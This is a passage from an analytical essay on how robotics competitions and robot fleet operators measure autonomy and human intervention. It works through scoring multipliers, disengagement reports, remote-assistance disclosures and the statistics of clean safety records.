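Practice and equipment also affect the ranking. MARBLE rehearsed its launches until each took less than a minute of the hour. After reviewing the Husky failure, the team identified a need for better vibration isolation. CERBERUS's supervisor had worked with several computers in the earlier rounds, and the team built a better interface before the final. These improvements all help in a real mission, but they can raise a team's score without improving the robots' decision-making, so the final scores don't measure autonomy alone.

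Restricting contact is still useful because it forces developers to make robots that keep working when the link fails. Teams also do not know the course in advance, so it is hard to succeed with a robot built for a narrow demonstration. However, researchers need to run the same robots with and without an operator to learn how much the operator contributes.

DARPA cancelled the Subterranean Challenge's cave round because of COVID-19, so CSIRO Data61 staged one itself, with four 60-minute runs. Replaying the logs showed that operators had done very little to direct the robots, according to *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022). That suggested the robots might not need them. The researchers then ran 16 missions, some with an operator and some without. Teams with an operator found more objects and covered more ground overall, but the results were similar in routine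 conditions. The operators helped mainly by sending robots to promising areas and getting them through places where the software tended to fail, much as MARBLE's supervisor did in the fog.

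## Competitions that penalise human help

Some organisers let operators help as much as they like and adjust the score accordingly. They may give a bonus for autonomous runs, penalise each intervention, rank autonomous robots separately or multiply the times of remote-controlled ones. A team whose software fails can still score something by driving the robot manually, but the organisers have to decide how much to reward working without help.

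### RoboCup Rescue and its test lanes

The RoboCup Rescue Robot League has held contests for disaster robots for more than 20 years. Its arenas consist mainly of test lanes, which are short courses of gravel, ramps, stairs, doors or stepped blocks that anyone can rebuild to the same dimensions. The lanes are based on standard test methods that NIST helped develop. Emergency services use such tests to compare commercial robots and measure operators' skill. Operators once drove the robots on every mission, according to the league's *Robocup Rules 2011* (2011).

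Under the RoboCup Rescue Robot League's *RoboCupRescue Rules 2026D* (2026), a robot has ten minutes to cross a lane up to ten times, while its operator sits where they cannot see it. A crossing earns one point if the operator drives the robot remotely, and 15 if they do not touch the controls from one end zone to the other. If the robot gets stuck partway, the operator may drive it the rest of the way, but the whole crossing then earns one point.

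Other tasks have score multipliers. Points for inspecting or handling objects rise tenfold if the arm works by itself, and twentyfold if the robot also drives itself to the task. In a maze that robots must map, autonomous exploration multiplies the score by five, and remote driving over a deliberately degraded radio link doubles it.

The rule for crossings is all or nothing, so a robot that covers 95% of a lane alone and then needs one instruction scores the same as one under remote control throughout.

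A team's result also depends on its rivals, because the league divides each mobility score by the best score in that lane. If one robot makes ten autonomous crossings, it scores 150, and a team that drives ten perfect crossings by hand gets 10/150, or about 7%. If no robot crosses autonomously, the same ten manual crossings get 100%.

The league also ranks autonomy separately. Its certificate for autonomous mobility requires at least six autonomous crossings, and remote-driven ones do not count, although both kinds count towards the main trophies. With a separate ranking, the league does not have to decide how many remote-driven crossings equal an autonomous one, but that ranking cannot produce an overall winner.

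The league allows ten crossings so that a robot can show it is reliable, but ten is a small sample. A robot with a 74% chance of completing each crossing would still complete ten in a row about one time in 20.

### MBZIRC's manual mode

The Mohamed Bin Zayed International Robotics Challenge (MBZIRC), held in Abu Dhabi, ranked any autonomous score above any manual score. *Skyeye Team at MBZIRC 2020* (2021) describes its firefighting event, in which up to three drones and one ground vehicle had to put out six simulated fires in and on a 15-metre structure. Each fire was worth up to one point. A run became manual as soon as a person intervened, and the only interventions allowed were refilling water and changing batteries or blankets. A manual score could still break a tie between autonomous scores.

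A team that earned 0.1 points autonomously would therefore beat one that changed a battery at the start and then put out all six fires. This strongly encourages teams to develop autonomous robots, but the ranking is a poor guide to which team would save a burning building. MBZIRC also deducted 25% for using high-precision satellite positioning, so it penalised some dependence on outside equipment as well as on people.

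The University Rover Challenge (2023), a student contest for Mars rovers, had a milder rule that let teams intervene to fix a broken rover for a 20% penalty. If the penalty applies to the whole mission's score, intervening is worthwhile only when the team expects it to raise the pre-penalty score by more than 25%.

### People and software driving the same rovers

The Earth Rover Challenge compares AI models with human drivers on the same missions. Both control small pavement robots in several cities over a mobile link, at up to about 3 km/h. Each mission is a series of GPS checkpoints and is worth 1 to 10 points, depending on difficulty. A person called a "robot walker" follows each rover, and if the rover needs that person's help, its driver, whether human or AI, gets no points for the mission.

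This design doesn't need a bonus for autonomy, because the organisers can compare AI and human drivers directly. At the 2024 contest, the best AI team scored 15.4 and the best human 42.0, according to the Earth Rover Challenge's 2026 website. In 2025, the scores were 23.78 and 30.0.

The organisers reported that the AI reached 37% and then 57% of the human level, using the 2024 human score both times. Against the best human score of 2025, the AI reached 79%. The score gap between the AI and the top human shrank by about 20 points, but 12 of those came from the drop in the top human score. The locations also changed between contests, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

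The missions differ from ordinary pavement deliveries in two ways. A rover reaches a checkpoint by coming within 15 metres of it, so it could still be on the wrong side of the street. The video also arrives about half a second late, which makes remote driving worse, so the human scores understate what people could do over a faster link.

### The Beijing half marathons

Beijing held the first half marathon for humanoid robots on 19 April 2025. Robots could run autonomously, follow along or take remote commands from engineers, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Insider Details of Humanoid Robot Marathon Regulations Unveiled*. Helpers could change batteries during the race, and a team could switch to another robot if it took a ten-minute penalty. Six of the 20 teams finished. The winner, Tiangong Ultra, followed a human pacer and took 2 hours 40 minutes 42 seconds, with three stops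 to change batteries.

UNB (2026) reports that more than 100 teams entered the second race, on 19 April 2026, and that about 40% chose autonomous navigation. The organisers multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2. They also set stricter limits on human involvement, according to eWeek's *100+ Humanoid Robots Set to Race in Beijing’s Half-Marathon*. Engineers could still steer a robot for the whole race if they accepted the multiplier.

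DW reports that a remote-controlled robot finished first in 48:19, but the title went to an autonomous robot that took 50:26. Both times beat the human record of 57:20, but the multiplier for remote control raised the first robot's time to 57:59.

The remote-controlled robot loses if its time multiplied by the penalty, m, is longer than the autonomous robot's time. In seconds, this means:

2,899 × m > 3,026, or m > 1.044

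| Multiplier | Remote-controlled | Autonomous | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 48:19 | 50:26 | Remote-controlled |
| 1.04 | 50:15 | 50:26 | Remote-controlled |
| 1.05 | 50:44 | 50:26 | Autonomous |
| 1.20 | 57:59 | 50:26 | Autonomous |

Raising the penalty from 4% to 5% would have changed the champion, even with the same runs from both robots. With a penalty factor of 1.2, the autonomous robot could have taken another seven and a half minutes and still beaten this rival.

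Xinhua's *Humanoid robot surpasses human half-marathon world record in Beijing* (2026) calls both robots "Flash", so they may have been the same model. If so, the 4.4% difference in their times is a rough measure of how much autonomy slowed the robot on that course. The comparison uses only one run in each mode, by different teams, so a stumble or a slow battery change could account for the difference.

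Football at the World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing in August 2025, needed no multiplier because the robots played without remote control.

### What a multiplier expresses

According to UNB, the organisers in Beijing adjusted the remote-controlled results by a factor of 1.2 to encourage development. They could have chosen 1.1 or 1.5 for the same reason.

RoboCup Rescue has raised its reward for autonomy several times. An autonomous crossing earned four points in the league's *RoboCupRescue Rules 2023.VerE* (2023). Notes from its *2025-02-21 Team Leader Meeting* (2025) list six points, but *RoboCupRescue Rules 2025F* (2025) awards ten, and the figure rose to 15 in 2026. A remote-driven crossing earned one point throughout. The reward for an autonomous crossing therefore almost quadrupled in three years, although autonomy did not become that much more difficult or useful. A robot that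 made two autonomous crossings would have lost 8–10 in 2023 to one that made ten under remote control, but would have won 30–10 in 2026.

Organisers also use multipliers to promote goals besides autonomy. *Transferability Through Cooperative Competitions* (2026) proposes a contest that gives higher scores for more autonomous behaviour, and ten times the usual points to a team that completes a milestone with another team's software. The tenfold multiplier is meant to encourage teams to share their work, not to measure how much better the borrowed software makes a robot.

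The value of autonomy also depends on the job. Suppose a delivery robot costs 5 an hour to run and a remote driver costs 20. An hour of remote-controlled work then costs 25, so an autonomous robot could take five times as long for the same money, which would justify a multiplier of 5. For a robot searching a burning building, speed matters far more than one operator's wages, so the multiplier should be close to 1 unless the radio link is likely to fail.

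A buyer could not tell from either figure how well a robot works. The number of crossings it completed in each mode is more useful for that than its score. NIST's *Performance Metrics and Test Arenas for Autonomous Mobile Robots* describes objective performance evaluation as one purpose of the league. The lanes provide this because they are the same for everyone, while the 15-to-1 bonus reflects a separate choice about what to reward.

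Organisers could also make the penalty proportional to the help. If they added each second of operator control to a robot's finishing time, a robot controlled throughout would have its time doubled, while one that needed 30 seconds of help would have 30 seconds added. Unlike RoboCup's all-or-nothing crossings, this would reward a robot for asking short, clear questions. It would still rest on a judgement that a second of a person's attention is equal to a second of the robot's time.

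### What counts as help

A multiplier is fair only if everyone agrees on what it applies to, and contests treat similar kinds of help very differently.

| Help | Contest | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a battery | MBZIRC 2020 | The run becomes manual |
| Changing a battery | Beijing 2025 | Lost time only |
| Repairing the robot | University Rover Challenge 2023 | 20% penalty |
| Taking over halfway | RoboCup Rescue 2026 | 1 point instead of 15 |
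| Touching the robot | RoboCup Rescue 2026 | A reset of at least two minutes |
| Managing its cable | RoboCup Rescue 2026 | None, if one handler stays at the lane entrance |
| Help from the person following | Earth Rover Challenge | No points for the mission |

A battery change supplies energy but no information, so needing one is weak evidence of how well a robot perceives and plans. The need matters more if the robot is meant to work where nobody can reach it. A reset can also help with navigation, because the RoboCup team frees the robot from whatever trapped it by carrying it back to the previous end zone.

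People can also help by deciding when a robot should abandon an attempt. *TCAM for Autonomous Deformable Manipulation* (2026) describes the winning entry in a contest for robots that handle T-shirts, where the organisers multiplied the points for each completed shirt by the team's declared level of autonomy. The robot handled the shirts autonomously, but when an attempt was clearly failing, the team stopped it and reset the robot to avoid wasting time on an uncertain recovery. The team was therefore detecting failures for the robot, which is one of the hardest parts of operating autonomously.

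### Detecting hidden control

A large bonus for autonomy gives teams a reason to conceal help. In RoboCup Rescue, each team supplies a proctor to score other teams' trials, and experienced judges oversee the semi-finals. For an autonomous crossing, the operator's hands must stay off the controls. A proctor can see whether they do, but cannot rule out commands from a teammate's laptop by watching one person's hands.

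Two of the league's 2026 rules make a better test possible. An autonomous robot must do all its computing on board, and it must be able to keep moving and acting if it loses contact with the operator station. A judge could therefore cut all the robot's links at a random moment and see whether it carries on. The test would not show whether someone had already sent the robot a complete path, but the league allows operators to set waypoints in the end zones.

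In the Earth Rover Challenge, the organisers could not block human help by cutting the rover's internet link without also disconnecting the AI models. The models run on the teams' own computers and send every command over that link. To rule out human help, the organisers would have to supervise those computers or run the models themselves.

IGVC, a contest for student-built ground vehicles, requires a light that flashes while a vehicle is in autonomous mode, and its judges hold the wireless emergency stop. The light makes a declared change of mode easy to see from a distance, but it cannot show that a team is steering the vehicle while the software still reports autonomous mode.

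### Courses the robots already know

RoboCup teams may map the lanes in advance, even for the finals, but not the maze. The league's bonus for autonomy is 15 to 1 in the lanes and only 5 to 1 in the maze, so robots earn the larger bonus where teams can map in advance. The maze is also far from solved, since no team could fully complete the league's mapping challenge as of the 2025 championship (RoboCup Rescue Robot League, 2025).

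More than 70 teams took part in a full rehearsal in Beijing a week before the 2026 race, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Race to Start This Weekend!* (2026). They ran on the actual 21.1-kilometre course (Malaysian Business, 2026), so they already knew its slopes, tight turns and obstacle zones on race day. Barriers or planted strips separated the robots from the human runners. The winning time is strong evidence that a humanoid can run fast and follow a known route by itself, but weak evidence that the same robot could cross an unfamiliar town.

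It is reasonable for a competition to let a robot know the route in advance if the real job involves repeating it. *ELROB 2026* (thecommunitypractitioner, 2026) describes the "Mule" task at the European Land Robot Trial, in which a vehicle follows a person to learn a route, drives back alone and then repeats the route autonomously. A supply vehicle would often work this way, and a delivery robot also covers the same streets every day. Such a test leaves out new obstacles on a known route, such as a skip that builders have put across the pavement.

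The Earth Rover Challenge includes both sites where teams have practised and sites that are new to them. If the organisers published separate scores for the two kinds of site, readers could see how much a model's performance depends on knowing the place.

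## Measuring autonomy in working deployments

A company with a working fleet chooses its own streets and usually decides for itself what counts as help. Its figures can cover far more driving than any competition, but they are harder to compare, because competition organisers give every robot the same course and set the definition of help themselves.

### Measures that disagree

Distance per intervention is the distance travelled divided by the number of interventions. Companies can also calculate operating time per intervention, or the share of total distance that robots cover without human control. Requests per mile measures how often robots ask for help, including requests that no one answers. Handling time is how long an operator spends on each request. A company can also report the share of tasks, such as deliveries, that its robots complete without help.

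Suppose three delivery robots each make 100 trips of one kilometre. Operators often drive the first for a few metres, occasionally drive the second for much longer, and only answer yes-or-no questions from the third.

| | Short drives | Long drives | Questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help over 100 km | 200 drives of 4 m | 10 drives of 80 m | 300 answers |
| Share of distance driven alone | 99.2% | 99.2% | 100% |
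| Distance per intervention | 500 m | 10 km | 333 m |
| Handling time for each | 20 seconds | 3 minutes | 10 seconds |
| Total operator time | 67 minutes | 30 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Trips completed without help | 0% | 90% | 0% |

The robot that only asks questions drives the largest share of its distance alone but the shortest distance per intervention. The other two drive the same share alone, although one needs help 20 times as often. The bottom row is calculated as if help were spread evenly over the trips. If help came at random instead, the robot with short drives would finish about 14 of its 100 trips alone.

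Measuring autonomy by distance driven also ignores the time a robot spends stopped. A robot that waits ten minutes at a kerb for an operator's approval and then crosses by itself is still counted as 100% autonomous.

The rate of requests also depends on which miles are counted. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). If such a fleet made one request every ten miles, it would make about one for every five miles driven with a passenger. Raw counts are misleading when a fleet is growing. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled while its crash rate per mile fell (Enrico, 2026, *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*). Crash rates also differ between cities, and a national average would hide those differences (Archer, 2026, *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash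 rate among major US cities*).

Serve Robotics' December 2026 results are hard to interpret because it is not stated whether the company counted interventions per hour or per kilometre. Rojas reports that its new navigation model cut supervisor interventions by a third overall and raised robots' speed by more than 50% in difficult, crowded places. A robot that travels 50% faster and needs help equally often per hour needs a third less help per kilometre. Higher speed could therefore explain part of the improvement if Serve counted interventions per kilometre. If it counted them per hour, the improvement per kilometre was larger than a third.

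### Where the Seoul figure comes from

Woowa Brothers, which runs the Baemin delivery platform, announced on 2 December 2026 that delivery robots in Seoul cover 99.2% of their distance autonomously. This figure comes from the company, not an independent study. 변 (2026), in *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다*, reports that the robots have travelled more than 40,000 km autonomously in total.

The service began in February 2025 with four robots around one shop in the Gangnam district. It now has more than 20, which operate 14 hours a day and drive themselves more than 7,000 km a month, according to *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026). If the 99.2% applies to a recent month, people controlled the robots for about 56 km of it. At 4 km/h, that is 14 hours of driving in a month with about 420 hours of service. Remote driving would occupy one operator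 for about 3% of those hours, so most of the operator's work is probably watching, answering and checking, which a measure based on distance doesn't count.

One operator now oversees more than 20 robots, up from two or three at the start, but few of those robots are moving at once. The whole fleet covered 7,000 km in 420 hours, or about 17 km per hour, so at 4 km/h each, only about four robots would be travelling at any moment.

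Woowa Brothers also says that interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their initial level. It doesn't give the initial rate, so the current rate could be one per delivery or one per hundred. Average distance per order rose by 17% between March 2025 and October 2026, so interventions per kilometre probably fell slightly further, to about a ninth. The improvement is more convincing because the time from dispatch to pickup fell by 17% over the same period, so the robots were not avoiding interventions by travelling more slowly.

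Part of the fall may have come from a change in the operators' work. They used to watch every robot continuously, but now the system gives them a task only when a robot needs help. Lee reports that the company credits this change for its gains. An operator who is not watching cannot step in early out of caution, so interventions would fall even if the robots had not improved. To separate the two causes, Woowa Brothers would have to run the same robots under both arrangements.

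Rojas's headline also says that staff steer the robots through every crosswalk. The company did not announce this, and it fits poorly with the figure, because eight metres per kilometre is barely enough to cross one street.

In August, Kim Byung-oh, the head of Woowa's robotics laboratory, had already put the share at about 99% in an interview with 전 (2026), published in *2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화⋯라이더와 공존시대 연다*. Kim described the remaining work as a fight to reduce the last 1%. At this level, going from 99.0% to 99.2% removes a fifth of the human driving, and reaching 99.9% would remove nine-tenths. *장마철에도 25분만에 '띵동'…로봇, 배달시장 '게임체인저' 부상* (전, 2026) reports an average delivery time of about 25 minutes during July's rainy season.

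### California's disengagement reports

For more than a decade, the best-known public measure of self-driving cars was the disengagement. California's rules defined it as a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology had failed, or because safety required the test driver to take control immediately. Companies with testing permits reported their disengagements and mileage to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) every year. *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), the DMV's last annual release, covers more than 9 million miles up to November 2025.

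Companies differed in which takeovers they counted. In its first report, Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, listed 341 disengagements in about 424,000 miles, or one every 1,244 miles. Its cars had left autonomous mode many thousands of times, but Google classed most of these as routine. To help decide whether safety had required a takeover, Google simulated what would have happened without it. This is a reasonable engineering method, but it makes a public statistic depend on a company's own simulator.

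News outlets ranked companies by miles driven per disengagement. In 2019, the Chinese company Baidu ranked first, with one disengagement every 18,050 miles, ahead of Waymo with 13,219 and Cruise with 12,221. Baidu had reported one every 206 miles a year earlier, and easier routes or different counting probably explain part of the 88-fold improvement. Its 2019 figure was also based on only six disengagements, so chance alone leaves a plausible range of about 8,000 to 49,000 miles, which includes both rivals' results.

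The ranking also gave companies a bad incentive, because they could improve their position by testing on quiet roads or encouraging drivers to wait longer before taking over. A test driver who takes over early, before a doubtful manoeuvre, is doing the job well but may add to the count. The California DMV says the reports were not designed for comparing companies.

Disengagement reports also left out remote assistance, because the car's software keeps driving throughout. A company could report no disengagements even if its cars requested advice on every street. Companies did not have to report disengagements under the deployment permits needed to run a commercial service, so the reporting ended when cars began carrying paying passengers.

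### What replaced them in 2026

The California DMV adopted new autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026 (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). In its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), the department explains that disengagement reports gave no meaningful safety insight because they included precautionary and routine takeovers. Commenters on the draft rules had asked for a narrower measure to avoid what they saw as burdensome overreporting.

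The new reports cover four kinds of data, which California DMV's *Order to Adopt Title 13, Division 1, Chapter 1, Article 3.7* sets out for test vehicles:

- System failures, when a test driver takes over because a malfunction stops the automated system from driving reliably.
- Immobilisations, when a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely.
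- Hard braking on roads with limits of 35 mph or more, when the car brakes at over 5 m/s² for at least half a second and loses at least 3 m/s.
- Miles driven in autonomous mode, which allow anyone to turn the other counts into rates.

Companies must report failures and immobilisations monthly, with the time and coordinates of each. The requirements took effect 120 days after the rules did. Companies must report every system failure "irrespective of the results of simulations", so they can no longer use a simulator to exclude one. The DMV's February release says that companies will also have to report system failures, immobilisations and mileage for deployed vehicles, which closes the largest gap in the old system.

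Each time a car is immobilised, the company must report how long it was stopped, what staff tried before moving it, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of the company's cars were stuck within 50 metres of each other. The last detail would have been useful after San Francisco's blackout, when stalled robotaxis blocked one another.

The new measures still exclude most remote assistance. A car that waits in its lane for 15 minutes and then continues on an operator's advice does not meet the definition of an immobilisation, because nobody retrieved it or drove it. Waymo might have had to report only about 64 of its nearly 1,600 long stops during the blackout, the ones in which someone moved the car. The wording is not entirely clear, since the report form also lists cars "moved by command issued by the remote assistant".

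The narrower definition of a system failure also leaves more to the company's judgement. If a test driver takes over because the car is drifting towards a cyclist, the company has to decide whether a malfunction or the driver's caution caused the takeover. The new reports could therefore omit some dangerous takeovers along with the harmless ones that were too common in the old reports.

### What robotaxi companies have disclosed

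Cruise published the most informative figures on remote help in November 2023, a month after the crash that led to the suspension of its permits. The New York Times had reported that staff assisted its cars every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, then chief executive, responded that the cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time on average in complex cities. Cruise told CNBC that a session began every four to five miles and that it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars.

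These figures are consistent with each other. At an average of 12 mph, a car takes 22.5 minutes to drive 4.5 miles, and 3% of that is about 40 seconds per session. An assistant with 15 to 20 cars, each needing help 3% of the time, would have been busy for 45–60% of a shift. Vogt added that cars often requested help before it was clear they needed it, and resolved many sessions themselves before a person looked, so the session rate overstates how often people influenced the driving.

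Requests about stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of Motional's remote interactions to 6%, but these percentages don't measure how often its cars requested help. Suppose the cars made 100 requests per 1,000 miles in 2022, 90 of them about such obstacles. If the other ten requests stayed constant, the total would now be about 11, a fall of 89%. If the obstacle requests stayed at 90, the total would have risen to 1,500. A fall is much more likely because the cars have become better at avoiding obstacles.

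The replies in which seven companies withheld their request frequencies from Senator Markey, published together with Interiano's for Aurora, offer several reasons:

- Aurora writes only that the frequency varies and that its procedures are adequate.
- May Mobility argues that its rate changes constantly as the technology improves, that companies have no standard way to count, and that the numbers would therefore mislead. It also treats them as confidential.
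- Nuro warns that the details could create security vulnerabilities, compromise privacy or disclose proprietary information.
- Waymo considers the raw number of requests "not material" to how well its system performs, because the cars resolve most requests before an agent answers.
- Tesla skips the question, and cites trade secrets for what it leaves out.

Senator Edward J. Markey's office replies that companies that make bold safety claims owe the public this information, and that frequent guidance would undermine their claims of autonomy. It is most concerned about Tesla, whose staff can drive the cars remotely. In a letter to the road safety regulator NHTSA, Markey argues that the industry's promise of fewer deaths depends on "an honest accounting of how these vehicles operate".

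May Mobility is right that the counts are not comparable at present, which is a reason to standardise them. Regulators did so for crashes, and California has now done it for stranded cars. Waymo is also right that a raw count mixes real difficulty with harmless double-checking. But Markey had asked for both how often sessions occurred and what proportion led to human input that changed the vehicle's plan. The second figure addresses most of Waymo's objection, and a company that records every session should be able to calculate it.

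A rival could use a company's request rate to estimate its staffing costs, so a company acting alone has a reason to keep the rate confidential. This is a weaker reason for regulators not to require the rate from every company at once.

Markey's office goes too far in treating frequent requests for human help as evidence against autonomy, because Waymo's cars sometimes request help even when they could confidently proceed. A company that removed those checks to improve its published request rate could make its cars less safe.

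A standard also has to specify timing. In a later letter, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey questions Tesla's safety statistics for its driver-assistance system because they use a five-second disengagement window, while federal crash reporting uses 30 seconds. If a driver switches the system off ten seconds before a crash, the federal window includes the crash but Tesla's does not.

### Research robots, rovers and humanoids

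Researchers who run robots for months have often defined their measures more carefully than companies have. In the European STRANDS project, robots patrolled offices and guided people in a care home. Nick Hawes and colleagues (2017) report that the robots covered 116 km in a total of 104 days of operation. That is only about a kilometre a day, so distance per intervention would have been a poor measure of their work.

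The project measured how long a robot's system ran before it failed beyond recovery or needed expert help it had not requested. It also measured the share of permitted operating time that the robot spent on tasks. A robot that stayed switched on but did nothing would do well on the first measure and badly on the second, so the pair is hard to game. Asking for help did not end a run, which suits robots meant to recognise their limits.

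The CoBots at Carnegie Mellon had driven more than 1,000 km around office buildings by late 2014, asking passers-by to press lift buttons for them. Whether they did so "without help" depends on whether pressing a button counts as help. For a robot with no arms, it is probably fairer to treat this help as part of the design, and to count separately how often the robot had to wait for it.

Off-road trials can produce percentages much like Seoul's. Paul Furgale and Timothy Barfoot (2010) tested a rover that uses its camera to learn a route while a person drives it, then repeats the route by itself. Over 32 km, partly on rough ground in the Canadian Arctic, it drove 99.6% of the distance autonomously. People drove the remaining 130 metres or so, but a person had also driven every route beforehand to teach it to the rover. That teaching is a third of all the driving if the rover repeats a route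 only twice, and a negligible share if it repeats the route hundreds of times.

Makers of warehouse and factory robots mostly publish totals of finished work. Agility Robotics announced in November 2025 that its humanoid Digit had moved more than 100,000 containers at a warehouse in Georgia. Starship gives a similar kind of total for its pavement robots, which have reportedly made more than 10 million deliveries. These totals are good evidence that the robots do useful work, but they do not show how much human help the robots need.

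The humanoid maker Figure reported that by November 2025, its robots at a BMW plant in South Carolina had run for over 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 metal parts. Its targets were an 84-second cycle, correct placement of over 99% of parts in each shift, and no interventions. If each cycle loads three parts, loading 90,000 parts at the target speed would take 700 hours. The remaining hours could include waiting for the production line, slower early work or recovery from faults, and only a log of interventions could separate these. The target of zero interventions doesn't show how many occurred.

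### How much a clean record proves

The most serious failures are rare, so a company may have none to report. That does not mean that the true rate is zero.

Suppose failures occur independently at an average of λ per mile. The chance of driving N miles without one is e^(−λN). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

e^(−λN) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/N ≈ 3/N

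If a robot drives N miles without an intervention, the true intervention rate is, with 95% confidence, below about three per N miles. In 2010, engineers at the robotics company Willow Garage had a robot drive 26.2 miles, the length of a marathon, around an office without human intervention. That result is still compatible with a true rate of one intervention every nine miles.

Nuro told Markey that it had driven over 1.7 million autonomous miles with no at-fault incidents. The same calculation gives an upper limit of one at-fault incident per 570,000 miles, if Nuro's judgements about fault were right. Motional reported no crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part, but it gave no mileage in its letter, so nobody can calculate a limit.

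Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the US average of 1.09 per 100 million miles. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported in February 2026, this would take about 16 months. The small fleet of pavement robots in Seoul, at 7,000 km a month, would need more than 5,000 years.

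Rates can be compared sooner when the events are more frequent. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). That is about 64 Waymo crashes. For counts of this size, the 95% range is roughly the count plus or minus twice its square root, which here is 48 to 80 crashes, or 1.0 to 1.6 per million miles. The human rate is well above this range, so chance cannot explain the gap.

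These formulas assume that the rate stays constant and that failures are independent. A software update can change the rate, so miles driven with an old version are weak evidence about a new one. Failures with a shared cause, like those in the San Francisco blackout, are not independent. Ten million miles without a mass stoppage are weak evidence about that risk if they include only one or two large power cuts.

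### When fewer requests are a bad sign

A falling request rate can mean that robots handle more exceptions themselves or that they detect fewer of them. Suppose a fleet meets 100 true exceptions in 10,000 km. Its old software requests help with 98 of them and sends 400 unnecessary requests. New software requests help with only 60 and sends no unnecessary requests. Requests fall by 88%, from 498 to 60, but missed exceptions rise from 2 to 40. A company that published only the request rate would appear to have made great progress.

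Waymo cars have driven into closed freeway lanes, which shows why this matters. A car that fails to recognise a work zone sends no request for help, so the request count doesn't rise, while the distance it has driven alone keeps increasing until someone stops it.

Each measure therefore needs another beside it that would get worse if a company improved the first in the wrong way.

| Measure | Read it with | What it could otherwise hide |
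|---|---|---|
| Requests per mile | Missed exceptions, crashes and traffic violations | Robots that ask too seldom |
| Share of distance driven alone | Time spent stopped | Long waits for an answer |
| Handling time | Share of wrong answers | Operators who rush |
| Tasks completed without help | Lateness, damage and difficulty of the route | Slow robots or easy work |
| Interventions per mile | Whether operators were watching | Mistakes that nobody saw |

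Missed exceptions are the hardest of these to count because the robot did not report them. Crashes and complaints reveal only some. A company can also have people review a random sample of recordings from trips without requests for help and look for moments when the robot should have asked. If they check 1,000 km and find none, the true rate is probably below three per 1,000 km. For the fleet in the example, that sample would be large enough to reveal the problem with the new software, which misses four exceptions per 1,000 km, but too small to show that the old software missed only one per 5,000 km.
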